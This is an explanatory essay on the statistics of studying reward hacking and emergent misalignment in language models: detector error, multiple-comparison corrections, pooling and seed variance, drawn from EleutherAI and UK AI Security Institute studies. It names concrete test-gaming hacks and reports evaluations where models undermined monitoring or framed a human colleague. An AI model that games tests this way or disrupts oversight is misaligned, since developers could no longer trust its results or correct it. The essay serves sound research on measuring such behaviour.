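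Detector errors that affect both models equally do less harm to estimates of transfer gains. The false positives largely cancel, and the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by s − f (the catch rate minus the false-positive rate), which is 0.82 for METR's detector. Ratios are distorted more. With a perfect catch rate and 1% false positives, a tenfold rise from 0.1% to 1% would appear as a rise from 1.1% to 2.0%. Errors do the most harm when training changes how the model writes, so that the detector makes more mistakes on one model than the other. A false-positive rate of 1% for the comparison model and 1.5% for the trained model would create an apparent gain of half a percentage point with no change in hacking.

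Reviewing every flagged run by hand removes most false positives. METR did this in its tests of o3 because both of its detectors, a check for unusually high scores and a language model that read the transcripts, had very high false-positive rates. But this kind of review misses hacks that no detector flagged.

METR compared the two detectors on runs by an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). Both found the same two hacks, the language model found two more, and the score check found one more. The language model therefore caught two of the three hacks that the score check found, and the exact interval for that detection rate is 9% to 99%.

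Ecologists estimate animal populations from this kind of overlap. If the two detectors miss hacks independently, the estimated total is 4 × 3/2 = 6, which suggests that both missed one hack. Independence is doubtful, because both detectors could easily miss a subtle hack that fails to raise the score, and the true total would then probably be higher. When METR read every o3 run in the three task families where high scores had revealed hacks, it found far more hacks, because many attempts had failed.

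*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in coding, compares hidden tests, language-model judges and checks for edited test files with each other and with human review. It reports that the judges were highly effective in unambiguous cases and that hidden tests added little. When hacks are rare, researchers also need to review a random sample of unflagged runs. By the rule of three, if they find no hacks in 100 such runs, they can say with 95% confidence only that hacks make up less than about 3% of unflagged runs. Showing that the share is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 reviewed runs with no hacks.

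## Comparing many exploit types at once: EleutherAI's thirteen held-out exploits

A study that tests many exploit types separately is likely to find a small p-value somewhere by chance, because each test can produce a false positive. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which preceded its checkpoint study, measured transfer to 13 held-out exploit types.

The researchers used an earlier version of the same dataset, with about 750 coding problems and 26 exploit types. They first trained Alibaba's Qwen 3 models with reinforcement learning, varying the mix of exploit types and the training settings. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. The researchers considered such a prompt too unlike real training, so they switched to fine-tuning on example hacks.

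EleutherAI trained four models on 371 examples from 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 held-out types. Qwen 3 4B was too weak to study further. Its honest code often failed on edge cases, so it scored well on problems with inadequate tests just by writing bad code. After fine-tuning, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B both found about 35% of the held-out exploits when prompted to look for them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS-20B still hacked in about 25% of cases, but Qwen 3 32B hacked in under 5%.

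The gap of at least 20 points between the two models is a single comparison, so it needs no correction for multiple tests. With the 13 types as the sample, the 95% interval for a 20-point gap excludes zero if the gap's standard deviation across types is below about 33 points. The standard deviation would be higher than that if nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's extra hacks came from three types.

EleutherAI charts the hack rate for each exploit type. Fine-tuning generally made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. An exception was "mock functionality replacement", in which a solution uses Python's testing tools to make the scorer's comparisons always succeed. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B showed some ability to do this only after fine-tuning.

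That is weak evidence of a new ability if the type had few problems, and a later version of the dataset has only six of that type. A model that could already carry out the hack in 10% of attempts would fail on all six problems 53% of the time. Even if the model never hacked before training, it would have to hack at least five of the six afterwards for Fisher's exact test to give a p-value below 0.05. EleutherAI describes the overall increases on held-out types as significant but does not name a test.

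### Thirteen chances of a false alarm

If fine-tuning has no effect on any of the 13 types and researchers run an independent test on each at the 5% level, each test has a 95% chance of avoiding a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49%. With 26 types, it would be 74%. The chance of at least one false alarm in a set, or family, of tests is called the family-wise error rate.

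When the counts are small, Fisher's exact test can produce only a few different p-values, so its false-alarm rate is usually well below 5%. With 15 problems before training, 15 after and a true hack rate of 30% both times, the false-alarm rate is about 1.7% per type and 20% across 13 types. With a true hack rate of 2%, it is only about 1 in 80,000 per type. Multiple comparisons are therefore a greater concern when researchers prompt the model to hack, because the hack rate before training is then less likely to be close to zero.

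### Three corrections for one set of p-values

In a hypothetical experiment, a model attempts 15 problems of each of 13 held-out exploit types, once before fine-tuning and once after. The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of attempts as independent.

| Type | Hacks before | Hacks after | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
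| A | 0 | 10 | 0.0002 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |
| B | 0 | 9 | 0.0007 | 0.0042 | 0.0077 |
| C | 0 | 8 | 0.0022 | 0.0045 | 0.0115 |
| D | 0 | 8 | 0.0022 | 0.0050 | 0.0154 |
| E | 1 | 9 | 0.0052 | 0.0056 | 0.0192 |
| F | 1 | 8 | 0.0142 | 0.0063 | 0.0231 |
| G | 0 | 6 | 0.0169 | 0.0071 | 0.0269 |
| H | 0 | 5 | 0.0421 | 0.0083 | 0.0308 |
| I | 0 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.0100 | 0.0346 |
| J to M | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0125 to 0.05 | 0.0385 to 0.05 |

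Without correction, eight types are significant at the 5% level.

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, here 13, which gives a threshold of 0.0038. Types A to D have p-values below it. If none of the 13 types had a real effect, the chance of any p-value falling below the threshold would be at most 13 × 0.05/13, or 5%, even if the tests were not independent.

Holm (1979) showed in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* that the threshold can be relaxed after each success. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05/13, the next below 0.05/12, the third below 0.05/11, and so on. The procedure stops at the first failure, and neither that type nor any later one counts as significant. In the table, type E passes its threshold of 0.05/9 and type F fails, so five types are significant.

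To see why this is safe, suppose that m of the types have no real effect. When the procedure reaches the first of these, it has passed at most 13 − m types, all with real effects. At least m types remain, so the threshold is at most 0.05/m. The chance that any of the m types without a real effect has a p-value below 0.05/m is at most 5%.

Every result that is significant under Bonferroni's method is also significant under Holm's, which sometimes finds more under the same assumptions. Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, call Holm's method "uniformly better" and suggest that researchers neglected it because its usual description does not give p-values. They therefore provide an adjusted p-value, which for type E is 9 × 0.0052, or 0.047.

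The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the significant results (counted as zero if there are none). The type with the i-th smallest p-value has a threshold of 0.05 × i/13. The analyst finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, then declares that type and all types with smaller p-values significant. Types H to M are above their thresholds and type G is not, so types A to G are significant.

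Holm's method is appropriate if one false alarm on the list of significant exploit types would invalidate the conclusion. For example, a company that can monitor only one type might choose it from that list. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is appropriate if the conclusion depends on the list as a whole, such as a claim that hacking transfers to many types. One false alarm among seven would not undermine that claim.

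*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) illustrates the difference using a trial of heart-attack treatments with 15 comparisons of events after treatment began. The p-value for the reduction in deaths was 0.0095, which is significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold of 0.013 but not under Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0033.

Their proof assumes that the tests of types with no real effect are independent. In a transfer experiment, all the tests usually share one fine-tuned model, so an unusual training run could raise hacking on several types at once. Holm's method allows for dependence between tests, but a real change specific to one run would still look like an effect of the training method.

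### What correction costs when hacks are rare

With 15 problems before and after training and no hacks before, Fisher's exact test needs five hacks after training for a p-value below 0.05. Passing Holm's first threshold takes eight hacks, which give a p-value of 0.0022, since seven give only 0.0063.

Requiring three more hacks greatly reduces power. A model whose true hack rate after training is 30% produces at least five hacks in 15 problems 48% of the time, but at least eight only 5% of the time. A study that requires eight could therefore miss nearly every type with a real 30-point gain. For rare hacks, the stricter threshold would also prevent few false alarms, because they would hardly ever happen with a threshold of five.

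More problems per type would help considerably. With 60 problems, significance would require six hacks without correction for multiple comparisons and nine with it, and a model with a 30% hack rate would almost always exceed both. Repeating attempts at the same 15 problems would help less.

Some types cannot reach significance. In the later version of EleutherAI's dataset, the number of problems per type ranges from 2 to 125. With one attempt per problem, the lowest possible p-value for a type with two problems is 0.33, yet Bonferroni and Holm still count it as a test. A refinement for small counts excludes such types. In the table, types I to M have too few hacks to reach 0.05, however they are divided between before and after. Counting only the other eight types raises the Bonferroni threshold from 0.0038 to 0.00625, so type E passes.

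### Partial pooling

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) argue in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* that these corrections address the wrong question. An effect is rarely exactly zero, so researchers should worry more about getting its sign or size wrong. They recommend estimating all the effects together in a hierarchical model, which treats them as draws from a common distribution. The model moves each estimate toward the overall average, and moves noisier estimates further. This method, called partial pooling, is a compromise between estimating each exploit type separately and assuming that all types are the same.

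Exact zeros are more plausible for reward hacking than for the education programmes that Gelman and colleagues discuss, since a model may be unable to find an exploit either before or after training. But partial pooling is useful whenever the results for some exploit types provide information about the others, even if the effects are exactly zero.

In the beta-binomial model that Bowyer and colleagues applied to clustered questions, with average hack rate θ and similarity parameter d, the pooled estimate for a type with k hacks in n problems is

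(k + dθ)/(n + d)

The information from the other types therefore counts as d additional problems with a hack rate of θ.

In the invented experiment, the model hacked 65 of 195 problems after training, so θ is one third. The variance of the 13 counts is 16.2. If all types had the same hack rate, chance alone would give a variance of about 15 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 3.3. The ratio of the observed variance to this chance variance, 4.85, is a design effect equal to 1 + 14ρ, so the intraclass correlation ρ is about 0.275. Since ρ = 1/(d + 1), d is about 2.6.

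| Hacks after training | Separate estimate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 15 (type A) | 67% | 62% |
| 5 of 15 (type H) | 33% | 33% |
| 0 of 15 (types J to M) | 0% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 (an additional type) | 100% | 62% |

The estimates for types with 15 problems barely change, because the types differ so much that the others provide little information about any one of them. The estimate for the additional type changes a lot because it has only two problems, which provide little information. A full Bayesian analysis would also include the uncertainty in θ and d.

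When groups are similar, pooling has a much larger effect. Gelman and colleagues use data from coaching experiments in eight schools, where separate estimates of the effect on test scores range from −3 to 28 points and pooled estimates range from 5 to 11. In 1,000 simulations based on these schools, with small true differences between them, separate estimates produced at least one significant difference 47% of the time, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. Pooled estimates did so in 5% of simulations, and 89% had the right sign.

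Pooling can also reveal differences. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) simulates two models on three tasks, one of which has few questions. A bootstrap interval for the average difference includes zero even though the models differ. A beta-binomial hierarchical model reduces the noise from the small task by adding prior information about performance. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applies hierarchical models during testing and stops collecting data for an item or task once its credible interval is narrow enough. A transfer study could use this approach to devote more of its testing to the exploit types whose estimates remain uncertain.

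### When pooling hides a real transfer

The main objection to pooling is that it can hide a serious effect of training on one exploit type. Suppose a model asked to look for hacks succeeds on 20% of problems in every type before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning adds 30 percentage points in one type and nothing in the other 12. With 15 problems per type before and after, each measured gain has a standard error s of about 15 percentage points.

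Gelman and colleagues give a formula for normally distributed effects, which is equivalent to

pooled gain = μ + [σ²/(σ² + s²)] × (measured gain − μ)

Here μ is the average gain across types and σ is the standard deviation of the true gains. In this example μ is 2.3 points and σ is 8.3, so the fraction in square brackets is about 0.24. If the affected type's measured gain equals its true gain of 30 points, its pooled gain is only about 9 points, with a 95% interval from about −5 to 23. That interval includes zero and excludes the true gain.

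The separate estimate of 30 points is correct in this case, but researchers could not know that from the data. Among the 12 unaffected types, the largest measured gain would average about 24 points by chance alone. Shrinkage is reasonable given that much noise. The mistake is assuming that gains follow a bell curve, which makes a single gain far above the rest very unlikely.

A distribution with heavier tails would shrink an outlying type's estimate less. The model could also use what researchers know about the exploits. Gelman and colleagues stress that simple pooling requires exchangeability, meaning that there is no reason in advance to expect a larger effect in one group than in another. If there is such a reason, the model should include it. In EleutherAI's data, some exploits read leaked answers and others disable the tests, so a model could shrink each type's estimate toward the average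 for its own kind. Publishing the separate estimates alongside the pooled ones would let readers see which estimates pooling had changed a lot.

### Planned comparisons and hidden choices

A comparison chosen before the results are known needs less correction than one chosen afterwards. For a transfer study, the average gain over all held-out types is a natural primary comparison, with the separate types as exploratory results. Holm points out that his method can be limited to the hypotheses that were of interest in advance. If researchers named two exploit types beforehand, the first threshold would be 0.025, and six hacks out of 15 would meet it, instead of eight. Recording the choice publicly before the experiment makes it credible.

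A paper can report far fewer tests than its authors could have run. Gelman and colleagues discuss a study that found more daughters among very attractive parents, with a p-value of 0.015. Attractiveness had five levels and the survey had several waves, and Gelman and colleagues count 20 comparisons that the researcher could reasonably have made. The result does not meet the Bonferroni threshold for 20 tests, which is 0.0025.

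EleutherAI's first experiment had four models, two kinds of prompt and 13 held-out exploit types, which allowed 104 comparisons of hack rates before and after training. Testing each model at eight checkpoints, as in the later study, would raise the number to 832. Many of these comparisons overlap, so the chances of a false alarm are not independent, but a researcher who picked the most striking comparison could still easily be misled.

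Researchers also have to choose thresholds and definitions. EleutherAI's researchers say that the 10% threshold in their later study was arbitrary but that they explored no others, which rules out choosing it by comparing results. EleutherAI also revised its dataset, publishing nine versions in 2025 as it grew from 23 problems in June to about 1,560 in the autumn. Such revisions are normal, and the newer versions contain fewer accidental hacks, but revising becomes a statistical problem if researchers use the transfer results to decide when to stop.

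Averaging over reasonable choices is often better than picking one. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) treats prompt templates as a sample and uses a few trials to estimate how much performance varies between them. A transfer study could report the average gain over several prompts and how much the gain varies between them.

### One split out of ten million

There are 10,400,600 ways to divide 26 exploit types into 13 for training and 13 for testing. EleutherAI used one split and does not explain how it chose that one. Even a random split would be only one draw. If hack rates varied between all 26 types as much as they do in the invented experiment, the choice of which 13 to test would typically move the average hack rate by about 5 points. That figure does not include the effect of training on a different set of types.

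The split also determines how similar the training and test exploits are. In the later study, EleutherAI moved mock functionality replacement to the training set. Another training type lets a solution skip every test by including a secret token in a comment. One held-out type works almost identically but uses a different token, and one of the two hacks at the first checkpoint was of this type. Success on this type is weaker evidence of general transfer than success on an exploit that works differently from everything in training.

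Repeated splits would measure how much these choices matter. Researchers could draw ten random splits and, for each one, fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on one half of the exploit types and test it on the other. Each type would be held out about five times, with a different mix of training types each time. To save compute, they could instead do two training runs on a single split. They would train on one half and test on the other, then swap the halves, so that every type is held out once.

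The results of the ten splits are correlated, because two random training halves share 6.5 of the 26 types on average. Dividing the standard deviation between splits by the square root of ten would therefore give too small a standard error. It is better to average each type's gain over the splits that held it out and treat the 26 averages as the sample. This is still approximate, because a trained model's peculiarities affect the results for every type tested on it.

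Researchers could also keep near-identical exploits in the same half. If the average gain were much lower in these grouped splits than in random ones, much of the apparent transfer would be between near-identical exploits. Neither kind of split can show whether hacking transfers beyond this collection, where every exploit is a flaw in the scoring of a coding problem and every problem comes with a hint.

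## Two training seeds per model: the UK AI Security Institute's reproduction

Testing one trained model on many exploit types cannot show whether a second training run would give the same results. Researchers have to train again with a different seed to find out, as Golechha, Black and Bloom did for part of *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

The three researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. They set out to reproduce a 2025 result from Anthropic, where MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to reward hack on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated situations, for instance by sabotaging safety research. Researchers call this spread from narrow to broad misbehaviour emergent misalignment. Anthropic's models and training environments are private, so Golechha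 and colleagues used open models and built their own environments.

The institute measures a misalignment rate, the share of attempts in which a model behaves badly, and its misalignment evaluations serve as held-out environments. The statistical problem is the same as for hack rates.

The UK AI Security Institute trained four models: Olmo 3 with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 billion and 120 billion. The training tasks were competitive programming problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely solved. A model could pass the tests with any of three hacks. It could return an object that counts as equal to everything, end the program with a success code before the tests ran, or rewrite the test report to record a pass.

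In one setting, the prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them. In another, the researchers first fine-tuned each model on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that described the hacks. They then ran reinforcement learning without hints, using two seeds per model. Both Olmo models learned to hack in both runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did in either.

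The table gives the misalignment rates (%) for the four document-trained runs that learned to hack.

| Evaluation | Misaligned behaviour | Olmo 7B, seed 1 | Olmo 7B, seed 2 | Olmo 32B, seed 1 | Olmo 32B, seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betley et al. | Harmful answers to open-ended questions | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Alignment Questions | Hostile answers about oversight and autonomy | 5.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
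| Monitor Disruption | Undermining a planned system for monitoring AI | 4 | 10 | 9 | 15 |
| Frame Colleague | Inventing a compliance violation by a human trader so that the firm expands AI trading | 65 | 39 | 25 | 15 |
| Published composite | | 12.8 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 5.7 |

### 65% or 39%

The two composites for Olmo 7B, 12.8% and 10.0%, suggest that the result is fairly repeatable. The Frame Colleague rates varied much more, as the same model with the same data and settings framed its colleague in 65% of attempts after one run and 39% after the other.

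Whether sampling noise could explain the gap depends on the number of attempts. The study does not state this number, but the published rates suggest it is almost certainly 100. With 50 attempts, every rate would be an even percentage, which rules out 65% and 39%. With 200, about half the rates would end in .5, yet all the published rates for Frame Colleague and Monitor Disruption are whole numbers. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) also took 100 samples for each of their adapted versions of these two evaluations.

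With 100 attempts per run, the standard error of the gap is √(0.65 × 0.35/100 + 0.39 × 0.61/100), or 6.8 points. The 26-point gap is 3.8 standard errors, so the two runs did produce different models.

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of reinforcement-learning agents in small grid worlds, calculates what fraction of the variance between runs comes from evaluation noise. In the same calculation for Frame Colleague, the variance between the two rates is 338 squared percentage points. Sampling accounts for about 23 of these, or 7%, which is the most that running more attempts could remove.

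An interval based on the attempts describes a single trained model. It runs from about 56% to 74% for seed 1 and from 29% to 49% for seed 2, so each interval excludes the other run's result. For a claim about what this training does to Olmo 7B, the sample is the two runs. Their mean is 52%, with a standard deviation of 18.4 points and a standard error of 13 points. With one degree of freedom, the t multiplier is 12.7, which gives an interval of 52 ± 165 points, covering every possible rate from 0 to 100%.

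With two runs, the half-width of this interval is always 6.35 times the gap between them, so its width depends heavily on luck. The composites for Olmo 32B are only 0.6 points apart, which gives an interval of 6.0 ± 3.8 points. Two runs can easily land close together when the true spread is large, so this narrower interval may not mean the estimate is more precise. For Frame Colleague, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 8 points to beyond 50, the largest standard deviation a percentage can have.

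One remedy is to estimate the spread from several pairs of runs together. Golechha and colleagues have an extra pair because a configuration error also put the hints in the prompt for some document-trained models. In that setting, the two Olmo 7B runs scored 44% and 71% on Frame Colleague. Adding the Olmo 32B pair makes three pairs, with gaps of 26, 27 and 10 points. If the true spread is the same in all three, the pooled standard deviation is 15.8 points with three degrees of freedom, and the interval for document-trained Olmo 7B narrows to 16%–88%.

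That assumption is doubtful because the gap for Olmo 32B is much smaller. The two Olmo 7B pairs alone give an interval from about −5% to 109%, which again includes every possible rate.

The two seeds may also understate how much results would vary if someone repeated the whole procedure, including generating new documents and fine-tuning on them. Both runs of each model started from the same document-trained copy, so the difference between them reflects only variation from the reinforcement learning.

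### A composite that depends on one evaluation

Golechha and colleagues combine their evaluations into a malign generalisation score, which is an average misalignment rate. They report removing two of Anthropic's six evaluations from their metrics. One, Goals, had marked harmless evasive answers as misaligned. The other, Exfil Offer, required the model to decode a cipher, which most open models could not do.

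The published composites seem to include the two removed evaluations as zeros, instead of averaging only the remaining four. For seed 1 of Olmo 7B, the four remaining rates add up to 77. Dividing by six gives the published figure of 12.8, while dividing by four gives 19.3. For seed 2, the rates add up to 60, and dividing by six gives 10.0. The same calculation reproduces, to within rounding, all 12 composites that the study publishes alongside separate rates.

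This makes every composite a third lower than the average of the four evaluations. It does not affect comparisons between models within the study, but it would mislead anyone who compared the composites with another study's average.

A more serious problem is that Frame Colleague supplies 65 of the 77 points for seed 1, or 84%, and 65% of the total for seed 2. Leaving it out, as with code selection in the GPT-3.5 study, reverses the order of the seeds:

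| Run | Composite | Composite without Frame Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8 | 2.4 |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7 | 3.8 |

The right-hand column still counts the two removed evaluations as zeros. The order of the two seeds reverses for both models. For Olmo 7B, the reversed gap of 1.8 points is only about two standard errors of sampling noise, so it is weak evidence that seed 2 produced the more misaligned model. The order of the runs depends on how much weight the average gives to one scenario.

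The composite also hides how much the runs differ. Seed 1 of Olmo 7B scored 26 points higher than seed 2 on Frame Colleague but 1, 2 and 6 points lower on the other three evaluations. These differences partly cancel, and dividing their sum by six leaves a gap of only 2.8 points between the composites.

Golechha and colleagues acknowledge that the average is not ideal unless misalignment rises consistently in every evaluation, which it did not. They also say that Frame Colleague accounts for most of the increase, and they publish the separate rates that make these checks possible.

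Jose and Stastny reduced the problem by averaging ten measures, so each has a tenth of the weight. Eight come from Petri, an automated auditing tool that tests a model in many scenarios, and the other two are Monitor Disruption and Frame Colleague. The conclusions held when Jose and Stastny repeated their main comparisons without Monitor Disruption, where one group of models had scored badly even before reinforcement learning. However, the eight Petri measures are ratings of the same transcripts, so the ten measures provide less independent evidence than ten separate evaluations would.

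### Checkpoints, baselines and missing runs

Golechha and colleagues evaluated every checkpoint for one run. For the others, they picked a checkpoint by hand, soon after hacking had peaked. Because they based the choice on the hack rate rather than the misalignment rate, they had less room to pick a checkpoint for its striking result. But misalignment can change quickly soon after the peak, and two people could reasonably pick different checkpoints, so some of the 26-point gap between seeds may reflect the choice of checkpoint. A fixed rule, such as using the first checkpoint with a hack rate above 95%, would avoid the need for judgement. Averaging results over the three checkpoints after that point would also reduce noise.

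The study's baseline models went through the same reinforcement learning with the hacks disabled, but the Olmo 7B baseline also became slightly more misaligned. The researchers therefore consider the rise for seed 1 less clearly significant than the rise for Olmo 32B, although seed 1 has twice the composite score.

A baseline run also depends on its seed. If a single baseline run varied as much as the trained runs did on Frame Colleague, the standard error of the difference would be √(338/2 + 338), or 22.5 points, instead of 13. The baseline probably varies less, because low rates have less room to vary, but treating it as a fixed number leaves its variation out of the standard error.

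Fine-tuning on the documents also raised the composite for Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning. Measuring the rise from the original model would therefore attribute the documents' effect to reward hacking.

The table of document-trained results covers only the four runs, out of eight, that learned to hack. Their average composite is 8.7%, which measures how misaligned a model is once it has learned to hack, not the average outcome when developers train models in exploitable environments. If the other four runs had scored zero, the average over all eight would be 4.4%. The runs in the table all used Olmo and the missing runs all used GPT-OSS, so the effect of hacking cannot be separated from the choice of model.

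For the setting with hints in the prompt, the published table lists the runs with the most egregious misalignment, so averaging its rows would overstate the typical result. The study also opens with a chart of an Olmo 7B run that the researchers describe as one of their most misaligned. Picking the worse of two runs overstates the mean by 0.56 standard deviations on average, or about 10 points for Frame Colleague. The researchers say that they hand-picked their example transcripts and that misalignment was not consistently high.

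In a side experiment, Golechha and colleagues tested inoculation prompting, which tells a model during training that hacking is acceptable and which Anthropic had found prevents the wider misalignment. They tried six versions of the prompt, with one run each, and found no clear benefit. Single runs can easily mislead here, because six runs from identical training would typically span about 2.5 standard deviations. If we take the 7-point spread between the two Olmo 32B runs as the standard deviation, the six runs would span about 18 points on Frame Colleague even with no real difference between prompts. With the Olmo 7B spread, they would span about 47 points.

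Jose and Stastny tested inoculation prompting with five runs per condition on a different model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and found that it worked. The difference in models or in the number of runs may explain the disagreement.

### Variance when runs are crossed with environments

In the UK study, every run faces every evaluation. *Memory or a Clock?* analyses the same kind of design, with 30 seeds tested on a shared set of maps. It uses a model from generalizability theory, a method that psychologists developed for test scores that depend on both the person and the test. In a transfer experiment, the result for run s in environment e is

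result = overall average + environment effect + run effect + interaction + sampling noise

The environment effect is how much higher the rate is in this environment for every run. The run effect is how much higher it is for this run in every environment. The interaction is the remaining difference, such as when a run is unusually bad in only one environment.

If all these effects are independent, their variances add. With E environments, S runs and n attempts per cell, the variance of the overall average is

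σ²E/E + σ²S/S + σ²ES/(ES) + p(1 − p)/(ESn)

Here σE, σS and σES are the standard deviations of the environment effects, run effects and interactions, and p is the average rate. The formula divides each variance by the number of independent draws of that effect. There are only E draws of the environment effect, however many runs there are, but each of the ES cells has its own interaction. The same formula applies to a transfer gain, with the standard deviations measured on the gain and the comparison model's sampling noise added to the last term.

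Suppose that environments have a spread of 15 points, runs 5 points and interactions 8 points, with a rate of 10%. A study has five environments, two runs and 100 attempts per cell. In squared percentage points, the variance is

225/5 + 25/2 + 64/10 + 900/1000 = 45 + 12.5 + 6.4 + 0.9 = 64.8

The standard error is the square root of the variance, about 8.0 points. Environments account for 69% of that variance and sampling noise for just over 1%. The table shows what the researchers would gain from a larger study.

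| Design | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| 5 environments, 2 seeds, 100 attempts per cell | 8.0 |
| Twice the attempts per cell | 8.0 |
| Twice the seeds | 7.4 |
| Twice the environments | 6.2 |
| 10 environments, 4 seeds, 25 attempts per cell | 5.6 |

The last design uses the same 1,000 attempts as the first but spreads them over more environments and runs. This requires building five more environments and training two more models.

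The best use of a budget depends on the spreads. If runs had a spread of 18 points and nothing else changed, the first design would have a standard error of 14.6 points. Doubling the environments would reduce it to 13.7 points, and doubling the seeds would reduce it to 11.4. Researchers therefore need at least a rough idea of the spread between seeds before deciding whether to pay for more environments or more seeds.

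Which of the formula's terms belong in the standard error depends on the claim. A term belongs there if a repeat of the study would draw a new value for that effect.

| What a repeat would draw again | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Attempts only | 0.9 |
| Attempts and training runs | 4.4 |
| Attempts and environments | 7.2 |
| Attempts, training runs and environments | 8.0 |

A company can leave out the variation between runs if it has tested the exact model it will deploy. If it plans to retrain the model and use it in the same five environments, it needs the figure of 4.4. That calculation still includes the interaction between run and environment, because a new run brings new interactions with the old environments.

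#### The formula applied to Olmo 7B

The published rates for document-trained Olmo 7B give an estimate of the spreads. The gaps between seeds in the four evaluations are −1, −2, −6 and +26 points. If runs differed by the same amount everywhere, these gaps would be nearly equal, but their standard deviation is 14.7 points. Dividing by √2 and removing a little sampling noise gives an interaction between seed and evaluation of about 10 points.

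The average gap is 4 points, smaller than the gap of about 7 that interaction and noise alone would typically produce. The estimated variance of the run effect is therefore negative, and analysts usually set such estimates to zero. Seeds may still matter, because two runs are too few to distinguish a modest run effect from none, and the interaction is itself a difference between seeds. In this model, the seed seems to affect which kind of misbehaviour appears more than the overall amount.

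The estimated spread between evaluations is 22 points, far larger than either of the other two. The average rate over the four evaluations and two runs is 17%, with a standard error of 11.7 points. The multiplier for four evaluations is 3.18, so the interval runs from about −20% to 54%. More seeds would hardly narrow it, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the difference between one evaluation with a high rate and three with low rates.

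### Resampling runs and test items together

The variance formula needs an estimate of each spread. A bootstrap can avoid that step, but it has to resample both the runs and the test items. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) introduced the Multi-Bootstrap, which does this, together with 25 copies of the language model BERT that differ only in their training seeds.

The results form a table with a row for each run and a column for each test item. In each round, the analyst draws as many rows as the table has, at random and with replacement, so a run can appear more than once or not at all. The analyst does the same with the columns, then averages the cells where the chosen rows and columns meet. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of these averages forms the confidence interval.

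Drawing whole rows keeps each run's results together, and drawing whole columns keeps each item's results together, so the interval reflects both kinds of clustering. A bootstrap that drew single cells would ignore this clustering and give too narrow an interval.

To compare two training methods, the analyst calculates the difference between them in every round. If each trained model has a partner that started from the same checkpoint, the analyst draws the two together, which cancels the random variation they share. Otherwise, the analyst draws runs separately for each method. The p-value for an expected improvement is the share of rounds in which the difference is opposite to the expected direction.

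*The MultiBERTs* demonstrates the method on gender bias. The test measures how strongly a model's guesses about pronouns follow the gender balance of 60 occupations. The 25 copies had almost the same accuracy, but their bias correlations ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Further training on text with swapped pronouns lowered the range to between 0 and about 0.4. The two ranges overlap, so someone comparing one model of each kind could have found no improvement or even more bias. Across all 25 pairs, the correlation fell by an average of 0.162 (p = 0.001).

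The method does not solve the problem of having only two seeds, because its mathematical justification assumes large numbers of both seeds and test items. With two runs, half of the rounds draw both runs, a quarter draw seed 1 twice and a quarter draw seed 2 twice. For Frame Colleague, the averages are 52%, 65% and 39% respectively, so the 95% interval before adding sampling noise is 39% to 65%, which is just the range of the data. Two independent runs have a 50% chance of landing on opposite sides of the median of all possible runs, so an interval labelled 95% would contain that median about half the time.

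A bootstrap that resamples both the four evaluations and the two runs gives an interval of about 4% to 41% for the average misalignment rate of document-trained Olmo 7B. Unlike the t interval, it excludes zero, because positive rates cannot average to zero. Its upper limit is also too low. Frame Colleague is missing from 32% of the resamples, so the bootstrap is a quick way to discover that an average depends on one evaluation.

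Jose and Stastny's results illustrate the choice of unit of analysis when there are only four or five runs. The error bars in their main chart come from resampling evaluation scores pooled over runs. In an appendix they explain that this can understate the variation between runs, and they repeat the analysis with one score per run. Models fine-tuned on documents that presented hacking as acceptable scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on their misalignment scale after learning to hack. Models without those documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Because the groups do not overlap, an exact test gives the lowest p-value possible with so few runs, 0.008. The result is convincing, but only for the one base model and one training environment they used.

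### A million responses from twelve models

Testing more models answers a different question from testing more seeds. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment in 12 open models from four families, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on insecure code, with secure code as a comparison, using two seeds. They used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, so their results apply only indirectly to the UK study.

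Each trained model completed 240 sentences, including one about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust, three times each. Another model scored the 720 completions for alignment from 0 to 10. Across all checkpoints and settings, the study evaluated more than a million responses. The effect was significant with both seeds in only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, and with one seed in three others.

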